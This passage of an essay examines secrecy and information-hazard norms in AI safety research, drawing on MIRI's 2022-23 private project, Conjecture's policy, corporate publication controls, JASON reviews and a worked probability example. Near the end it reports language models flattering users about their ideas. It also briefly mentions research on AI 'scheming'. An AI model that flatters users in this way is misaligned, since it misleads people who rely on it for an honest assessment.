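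The leaders may also have believed something more modest than what their staff heard. Taylor recalled Soares saying that "we" must create a copy of a human mind using nanotechnology designed by an AI. Soares replied that he would have called this his current best concrete idea, one in which he didn't have particularly high confidence. Taylor also added Soares's clarification that the small group carrying out such a plan needn't be MIRI. As at Leverage, other people could hear a leader's tentative plan as a mission.

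### A private project in 2022 and 2023

A later MIRI project offers more direct evidence about secrecy and criticism, because several of its members described it soon afterwards. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a dialogue by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, Kwa says he joined a small team in September 2022. The team first studied whether an AI's abilities might suddenly outgrow the safeguards that had worked on weaker versions, then turned to the general theory of how minds pursue goals. Soares mentored them for one week in every six.

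The team could share its own ideas with outsiders as it saw fit, but ideas from Soares needed his approval. This rule was hard to apply when someone had her own idea while using a way of thinking that Soares had taught her. The point of the project was to absorb his way of thinking, so nearly everything the team produced owed something to him. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about which insights came from which. Kwa says this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all.

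Soares also kept most of his detailed ideas about AI from the team, because he thought they were too close to capability ideas. According to Kwa, Soares weighed the risk of sharing them against the reward, and reasoned that a good team could do good work without them and that this team probably wouldn't succeed anyway. Kwa thought the project would have been more likely to succeed with full access, though he wasn't sure.

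Kwa concluded that the team had been too cautious. Near the end of the project, they talked to Buck Shlegeris, a former MIRI researcher, who pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them earlier. The main one was that the team's ideas weren't different enough from those of other computer scientists to lead to many easy discoveries. Millidge had found the same error in the secretive researchers he met, who thought their ideas were newer than they were. In Kwa's case, a single conversation with a well-informed person corrected the error without any publication.

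The team had been cautious because it feared that Soares's way of thinking would spread through the safety community to companies such as OpenAI and speed up their work. For that to happen, the way of thinking had to be useful as well as spread. Kwa later estimated the chance of it spreading at roughly 15% if the team was careful, and 50% if the team talked to many people without publishing.

| Kwa's view | Chance that the way of thinking is useful | Chance of harm if careful | Chance of harm if the team talks widely |
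|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 45% | 7% | 22.5% |
| After the project | 15% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Being careful reduced the chance of harm by about 16 percentage points on the earlier figures and by about 5 on the later ones. The argument for secrecy became a third as strong because Kwa had become less impressed with the methods. He warned that people can hardly tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in cases like this, so the ratio means more than the figures. While the team thought highly of the methods, it also had more reason to avoid conversations that might have changed its mind.

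Soares objected to the suggestion that he was sure his ideas were dangerous. He wrote that he gave some probability to having ideas that could speed up AI if he worked on them, but that this was very different from being confident that any of them works. "Most ideas don't work!" he added. He also said that the team's agreement let one member, Vivek Hebbar, use his judgement about what to share, and that he had tried to tell the team this several times. If the team never understood this, it followed a stricter rule than Soares, its mentor, thought he had set.

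Others on the team were happier. Jeremy Gillen found the secrecy requirements basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life, though he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of the problem. Peter Barnett was disappointed with the results but thought he had learned things that would be hard to learn elsewhere. He said the team had often lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising. Hebbar was still somewhat excited about a direction he had begun that June.

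Secrecy was only one of the project's difficulties. Nobody on the team had much research experience, the problems were vague, and several members found Soares hard to communicate with. Soares said he had never offered to be a full mentor and had only reluctantly agreed to give occasional attention. An inexperienced team working on the same problems in public might also have failed, though it would probably have heard Shlegeris's objections sooner.

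Kwa proposed that a team like his should work in public until it starts to get impressive results, and only then go private. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once, so the team would have time to switch. The team would get criticism when it most needs it, while its ideas are untested. But people who have followed the public work will know where to look once the team goes quiet, as Soviet readers of the Smyth report did.

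### Secrets with commercial value

AI companies also keep research secret because competitors would use it. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, OpenAI and DeepMind were fairly welcoming to basic research until about 2022, then began to restrict what staff could publish as they commercialised their products and raced one another. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. It also reported that OpenAI had divided its staff into "tents". People developing one new model had to check that a colleague was in the same tent before discussing it in shared parts of the office.

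A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff read papers and blog posts before release, looking for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. He said this influences what people choose to study, since nobody wants to spend months on work they can't publish. A former OpenAI researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its drawbacks.

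This kind of review gives authors plenty of readers but little scientific criticism. If lawyers block a researcher's paper because it is embarrassing or commercially useful, she may conclude that it was important, though neither reason shows whether her results are correct.

Companies have a strong check on their capability ideas, however. They can train a model with a new method and see whether it performs better, and customers will notice if it doesn't. At a large company, the researcher with the training trick could have found out within weeks whether it worked. Safety ideas are harder to test this way. A method meant to keep a much more powerful future model honest may look fine on every current model, so its developers need outside critics more.

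In *Writing*, a collection of short posts, the researcher Daniel Tan (2026) guesses that AI companies have an "internal warehouse" of alignment findings that they can never publish because doing so would reveal too much about how they train their models. As a possible sign of this, he mentions that he found very little detail in a post by the AI company Anthropic about how it shapes the motivations of its model Claude. He may well be right, given how closely alignment research overlaps with research on training models, but a company with little more to say would also write a post short on detail. Simmel would have recognised the inference from missing detail to hidden value. If the unpublished findings exist, secrecy is hiding their value from outside researchers, who may be spending years rediscovering them.

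Misjudging a secret has larger consequences when the technology is more powerful. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI the year before, argued that it would be unsafe and unethical to train AGI in secret. He expected a company that reached AGI to hide it for months while using it to speed up its own research. Only a few dozen people might then have to work out whether the latest systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Even if the systems were safe, these few people would have enormous power.

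Kokotajlo used to think that openness was worse than secrecy because it would intensify the race and reward whoever cut the most corners. He changed his mind, but the earlier worry still applies, and a company could reasonably reply that it needs secrecy to protect its methods from thieves. His argument for openness doesn't depend on secrecy inflating researchers' sense of importance. A few dozen people with a sober opinion of their own work would still miss problems that thousands of outside researchers might find. If their isolation also made them overconfident, they would be less likely to ask for help.

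### Insularity without secrets

Transformer's article is mostly about researchers who are free to publish, and it attributes their insularity largely to causes other than secrecy. Much of their money comes from a small circle of donors connected with effective altruism. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has alone put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The researchers are concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many live with and date one another. They are also in a hurry. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, says three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

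The AI professor David Krueger has collected the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues. They say they don't know how to write such papers, they are too busy and nobody wants to, or "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." None of these reasons is secrecy, but the last helps explain why secrecy can seem to have little downside, as it did to MIRI in 2018. People who see no use for outside readers think they lose little by keeping their work from them.

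Open but insular researchers also make some of the mistakes that critics attribute to secrecy. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its answers. Specialists in language processing have complained that newcomers to the field ignore mainstream conferences and so tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Like Millidge's acquaintances and Kwa's team, these newcomers mistake old ideas for new ones, but they have published their work. Other researchers raised a similar concern about studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers don't want. They compared these studies to flawed research from 50 years ago on whether apes could learn language, and warned that a close-knit group who already expected AI to be dangerous might read too much into their results.

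Funding, geography and haste could also make a safety group inward-looking or lead it to think its ideas are newer than they are, so neither is much evidence that secrecy is to blame. The case for secrecy as a separate cause is strongest where a rule hindered someone who wanted to share or criticise particular work. Examples are Kwa's account of tracing each idea back to Soares and the former OpenAI employee's account of colleagues avoiding projects they couldn't publish.

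Critics can also respond to open work without an invitation. The complaints about interpretability and scheming came from people who had read the published papers. By contrast, Kwa's team heard Shlegeris's objections only when it chose to talk to him, near the end of the project.

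## Ways to keep secrets without overrating them

One commenter on Taylor's posts thought readers were making too much of MIRI's secrecy, because people who work for governments and military contractors live with stricter rules every day. They undergo long background checks, and they may discuss a secret only in a secure area with someone who needs to know it. Even in a small team, some members can't discuss certain projects with the others. They can't admit that some projects exist, and they can't use certain pairs of ordinary words together. When they don't know whether something is classified, they ask a superior who does. The commenter didn't know how MIRI applied its rules, but thought they sounded reasonable for an organisation that really needed secrecy and implemented it properly.

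Taylor replied that many mainstream organisations had worked against their own missions during the coronavirus pandemic. Another reader rightly called that a weak argument, because bad advice about masks is little evidence about secrecy rules. A better reply is that people can follow strict rules for a whole career, without obvious harm, and still overrate what they are guarding. The officials who read Teller's letters about the X-ray laser could obey every rule and never learn that his colleagues disagreed. Governments also have auditors, committees and rival laboratories whose staff hold clearances, while a small research group usually has none of these. The researcher with the training trick had the idea, decided it was secret and is the only person who has assessed it.

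A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared secrecy to psychiatric detention. Most people value personal freedom and can easily imagine how locking someone up "for their own good" could go terribly wrong, but that doesn't tell them which detention policy is best. The same is true of secrecy, so it helps to look at an actual set of rules.

### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture, the London company where Millidge used to work, published most of its secrecy rules in July 2022. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covered only ideas about capabilities and excluded information that would merely embarrass the company. That should have spared staff the kind of public-relations review that the former OpenAI employee described. Every project had one of three levels of secrecy.

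| Level | Who may know | Who must agree to make it more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Every project member and the coordinator |
| Private | Members of listed groups, such as all Conjecture staff | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody |

Connor Leahy, the chief executive, was the coordinator and had access to everything. He and the project's leader chose the secrecy level of each new project. Anyone could ask him to start a project as secret, and he had to justify a refusal. Any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable was supposed to start as secret.

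In the version for online forums, Conjecture explained with some arithmetic why it kept secrets even from its own staff. If each of 30 people has a probability *p* of never leaking anything, and they behave independently, then

$$P(\text{no leak})=p^{30}$$

A group of 30 people has a 74% chance of keeping a secret if each person is 99% reliable, but only a 21% chance if each is 95% reliable. The same calculation supports showing a secret to a few reviewers. Three people who are each 99% reliable will keep it 97% of the time, and the 3% risk of a leak is small compared with the benefit of three chances to find a mistake.

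Several of the rules could reduce inflated importance. Staff could say only that they were working on something secret, the rule Taylor had wanted at MIRI. Conjecture advised them not to brag, "especially to romantic interests", and not to hint at hazardous knowledge if they could talk about other work instead. It added that access to secrets didn't indicate status, since a junior engineer might know things that a senior one didn't. A researcher on a public project who thought an experiment might improve capabilities could also start a secret project to find out, whereas the researcher with the training trick ran no experiment. If the work turned out to be safe, it could be made public.

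Other rules worked in the opposite direction. One person could make a new project secret, but opening it up needed everyone's consent. If each person would consent nine times out of ten, five people would all agree about 59% of the time and ten people about 35%. A commenter on Conjecture's post noticed this and suggested a rule that became less strict as the group grew. When Leahy and a project leader chose a level, they were supposed to discuss what the project covered, where information about it already existed and who knew about it, but they didn't have to discuss whether the idea worked. Staff were also meant to treat a possibly hazardous idea as hazardous until they had checked with the project's leader. That rule is sensible for deciding what to talk about, but it encourages the slide from "big, if true" to "true" that Millidge describes.

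### How the rules worked in practice

There is little evidence on how to keep secrets without overrating them. In a retrospective that November, Conjecture (2022) wrote that the policy bound all employees, that many people had praised it, and that no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar. It gave no figures for secret projects, delays or leaks. It concluded that most of its efforts so far hadn't made meaningful progress on alignment. So four months of formal secrecy hadn't convinced the company's leaders that everything they did was very important, although the work they assessed was mostly public. They promised to publish faster and in rougher form so that outsiders could criticise them sooner, but they exempted hazardous work.

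Commenters on Conjecture's original post had expected delays. One, who worked at another organisation in the field, warned that a coordinator with power over many projects tends to slow them all down, and that outside reviewers take months over what should take days. He suggested deadlines, such as the same day for questions about sharing private work with a particular person and five working days for requests to change a project's level. He also worried that Leahy, as the only person who knew everything, would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with, so he recommended giving a second person full access.

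Anonymous critics of Conjecture raised the same concern about its staff in 2023. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, employees who can't see much of the company's work can't judge its strategy or tell whether it is adding to the danger from AI. The critics admitted they didn't know how much Conjecture kept from its staff. They also reported that staff often sounded very confident about results with fairly weak support, but their example was published work, so secrecy probably doesn't explain this. Conjecture called the critique a hit piece and said its strategy discussions with funders had amounted to a deeper audit than almost any other safety organisation had undergone.

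Millidge worked under the policy as Conjecture's head of research from September 2022 to May 2023, and he published his attack on such norms in 2023. He wrote that a secret project becomes a mark of status inside an organisation because it shows that managers trust the people on it more than their colleagues. He also complained that researchers who can't tell colleagues about their work become isolated and can't talk through their problems. He doesn't name Conjecture and may have had other groups in mind. If he meant Conjecture, a written statement that secrets confer no status wasn't enough to stop people from treating them as a mark of status.

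### Evidence before the label

Millidge's own remedy is a higher standard of proof. He thinks that people should call an idea infohazardous only when they have strong empirical evidence for four things:

1. It advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS.
2. It works on real machine-learning systems at scale.
3. The machine-learning community doesn't already more or less know it.
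4. It has no implications for safety, so publishing it would help only capabilities.

The first three conditions directly counter inflated importance, because a person who has met them has tested the idea and searched for it in existing work. The fourth is about the balance of harm and benefit. A new and powerful idea could still fail it, because safety researchers would need the idea too.

The second condition is the most expensive to meet. Testing a training method at scale takes computing power that few safety researchers have, and a successful test leaves the researcher with a working version of what she feared. Anyone who followed all four conditions literally would also have to treat an untested idea as harmless, and so might mention it to anyone. It seems better to apply the conditions to a researcher's claims than to her silence. She can stay silent about an idea that meets none of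 them, as long as she calls it untested and doesn't expect anybody to be impressed. Millidge, however, wants less silence as well as fewer claims.

The third condition is the easiest to check, so a literature search should come before any claim of danger. The search takes a few days and reveals almost nothing. It won't find unpublished failures, and finding an old paper doesn't always remove the reason for discretion. Conjecture, for example, considered it hazardous to reveal its interest in a published technique for faster training, since that could draw attention to the technique. But the secret there is the company's interest, and keeping it doesn't mean that anyone has made a discovery.

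Millidge also uses the history of machine learning to argue against leaving hazardous ideas to a trusted inner circle. He points out that most of the people who have advanced the field since 2012 weren't yet experts that year, when a network called AlexNet showed how well deep learning could recognise images. If only the experts of 2012 had known about later advances, almost none of these people could have contributed.

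The main problem for a circle that only reviews ideas is overload. Suppose that each of the roughly 600 people in technical AI safety submits two ideas a year, and that three reviewers each spend half a day on every idea. The reviews would take 1,800 days a year, or about eight full-time jobs. Four busy senior researchers couldn't do that in their spare time, but a field of 600 could staff it if it considered the work important. Asking people to search the literature before submitting would reduce the load.

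### Reviewers with clearances

JASON, a group of scientists, mostly academics, who review technical questions for government agencies, has long done this kind of checking for the American government. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) describes 30 to 40 members with top-secret clearances who meet in California for six weeks every summer. Between half and three-quarters of their studies are classified. Members think they are most useful on classified science because nobody can send it out for peer review, and because the small, isolated communities that produce it risk losing touch with reality.

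JASON's best-known successes are rejections. Finkbeiner reports that the Pentagon ended a programme to build an electric rail gun for the army after JASON found that fitting one on a tank "would require too many miracles". According to *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article by the watchdog group POGO, former State Department official Peter Zimmerman paid JASON $20,000 to examine a proposed "hafnium bomb". Its backers promised a weapon no bigger than a hand grenade that would explode like a small nuclear weapon. The scientists found fatal flaws, and Congress soon ended the programme. Zimmerman thought this saved at least tens of millions of dollars, though he isn't a neutral judge because he commissioned the review. His fee was also far below the average cost of a JASON report, which was roughly half a million dollars in 2019, when the group was spending about $7 million a year on 12 to 15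 reports.

An agency's own advisers may see the same flaws and be too polite to mention them. A sponsor gave Finkbeiner a hypothetical example in which a director's advisory board recommends more research on a technology that doesn't work, because its members hesitate to end the work. JASON can be blunter because it chooses its own members and has several sponsors. About ten years before Finkbeiner wrote, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ordered JASON to admit three people. DARPA supplied nearly half of JASON's budget and handled the rest. JASON refused and lost the money, and a more senior office had to rescue it. In 2019 the Pentagon tried to end JASON's contract. The nuclear weapons agency kept the group going, and Congress then told the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON (Federation of American Scientists, 2019).

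JASON's members spend most of the year doing research elsewhere, so they bring in recent knowledge that a closed laboratory may lack. But the group can itself become closed. One incoming head had been a member for 14 years, which was still below the median length of membership. No one can measure how much good JASON does, because it doesn't formally track what happens to its advice and most of its reports go into classified programmes.

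JASON's biggest weakness as a safeguard is that sponsors choose the questions and may ignore the answers. Sponsors told Finkbeiner that they don't ask unless they really want to know, so a manager who is sure that her secret programme is brilliant may never ask. Congress partly addresses this by refusing further money for some nuclear weapons programmes until JASON has reviewed them. JASON also accepts only specific, answerable questions. That suits checking a claim that a weapon will work, but it would have helped GCHQ less, because its managers didn't know to ask what banks might do with public-key cryptography.

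An AI safety group could pay a few outside experts to review its secret work. A funder could require the review, and someone other than the group's leader could choose the reviewers. Suitable reviewers may be hard to find, since many of the people best able to judge a capability idea work for companies that would use it.

### Showing that a secret is worth something

A review also gives outsiders a reason to believe in an idea they can't see. In the discussion of her posts, Taylor listed review as one of three ways to provide such evidence, along with demonstrating what the secret can do and producing public work that is impressive in the same way.

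A demonstration is most convincing when someone else sets the task. A researcher with a new training method could train two models on data supplied by an evaluator, one with her method and one without it, and give him both. He would then compare them on questions she had never seen, and learn how much the method helps without learning how it works. This protects onlookers from empty claims, and it may show the researcher that her method fails. But a successful demonstration reveals that such a method exists, which may be all that a competent rival needs. Demonstrations also suit capability ideas much better than ideas for controlling future AI systems, because nobody has those systems to test.

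Good public work is weaker evidence, since it shows that a person has had good ideas before, not that the secret one is good. Another participant in the discussion thought Yudkowsky had gained something like academic tenure this way, by showing insight in public and then getting support from donors for work they couldn't see. The participant thought such support could be reasonable, but that other people shouldn't trust Yudkowsky's opinions or follow his instructions when these depend on work he hasn't shared. Funders in general can likewise pay for secret research as a gamble without accepting its author's views on how soon powerful AI will arrive.

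Someone who doesn't want to demonstrate anything can still make a sealed prediction. She writes down what she expects and how confident she is, adds a long random number, and runs the text through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. She then posts the string. Nobody can work out the text from the string, and she can't find a different text that produces it. When she publishes the original text, including the number, anyone can rerun the function and confirm that she wrote it before she posted the string. Leaving a dated, sealed envelope with a friend would work nearly as well.

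Sealed predictions create the penalty for being wrong that Millidge found missing, but only if a researcher opens all of hers. Someone who seals ten independent predictions, each with a 20% chance of coming true, has an 89% chance of getting at least one right. If she opens only that one, she seems better at predicting than she is. She should number her predictions and announce in advance when she will open each one.

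Secrets should also have expiry dates. The researcher with the training trick went a year without having to reconsider keeping it secret. Conjecture planned to review its policy and access lists every quarter, but didn't require anyone to ask whether each secret was still worth keeping. An expiry date would require someone to ask. The secret should lapse on that date unless somebody gives a fresh reason to keep it, which reverses the burden of proof in Conjecture's rules. Expiry shouldn't trigger automatic publication, because information can become more dangerous with time, as the smallpox genome did.

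### Asking an AI model

An AI model can also review an idea privately. The system that Wen and colleagues built in 2025 did somewhat better than chance at judging unpublished ideas. An AI agent that writes and runs code can also set up the small test that the researcher with the training trick never ran.

Flattery could make the model's opinion worthless. *Raemon's Shortform*, an undated series of notes by someone who helps run LessWrong, reports that 10 to 20 new users a day submit posts about a discovery they made while talking to a language model. The posts usually look AI-generated, and their evidence usually comes from prompting a model to play a self-aware AI. These users could have a model review their ideas at any hour, but it evidently didn't dissuade them. However, people whose model told them their idea was old or wrong had nothing to post, so the number doesn't show how often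 models flatter.

A model's praise is informative only if the model praises good ideas more often than bad ones. Take an idea with a 7.5% chance of being important. If the model praises 90% of important ideas and 80% of the rest, its praise raises that chance only to 8.4%. The researcher can test the model by showing it 20 recent ideas whose results she knows but it doesn't, describing each as her own, and counting how many of the failures it praises. She should also ask for the closest earlier work and the likeliest reason for failure before asking for a verdict. She should use a model that runs on her own computer, because sending a capability idea to an AI company's servers shares it with one of the companies she is trying to keep it from.

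### One researcher and one idea

Suppose the researcher with the training trick starts again and uses these safeguards in order. She first writes down the idea and her estimate of the probability that it is important. She uses 7.5%, the figure for ideas that worried their authors in the thousand-idea example. She seals the note and marks it with a date one year away. She tells nobody that she has found anything dangerous.

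Next she spends two days searching the literature with the help of a model on her own computer. Suppose such a search finds an earlier attempt for half of all unimportant ideas and none of the important ones (all numbers here are invented). If she finds an earlier attempt, she can stop worrying. If she finds nothing, the odds that her idea is important double, and her estimate rises to 14%.

Then she runs a small test. She trains one small model in the usual way on a full dataset and another with her trick on a tenth of the data, then compares their scores. Suppose 90% of important tricks pass this test, and 20% of the others do too, because many methods work on small models but fail on large ones. If hers fails, her estimate of the chance that it is important drops to 2%. She could then publish the failure and save somebody else the trouble.

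If the trick passes, she shows it to one person outside her group who knows training methods and can keep a secret. She asks him in writing whether it works and whether it is new, and only then whether she should publish it. Suppose he approves 80% of the important ideas that get this far and 20% of the others.

| Step | Estimate after a good result | Estimate after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search | 14% | Close to 0% |
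| Small test | 42% | 2% |
| Outside reviewer | 74% | 15% |

Of 107 ideas like hers, about eight would pass all three steps, and about six of those would be important. Two other important ideas would fail a step, so if she thinks a leak could be catastrophic, she may decide to keep her idea secret even after a bad result, when she expects it not to work.

At 74%, she has a serious case for secrecy but hasn't yet met Millidge's second condition. She could ask someone with more computing power to run the blind comparison on larger models. If the trick passes that test too, she can reasonably call it an information hazard.

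When her date arrives, she searches the literature again and opens her note. If another group has published the trick, she can talk about it freely and see how good her first estimate was. If nobody has, that is mild evidence that the trick doesn't work. Suppose she never got the larger test, and that if the trick works, there was a 40% chance someone else would have published it within the year. Her estimate should then fall from 74% to about 64%, or by less if companies are likely to have found the trick and kept it to themselves. She can keep the secret for another year after writing down a new date and the lower estimate.
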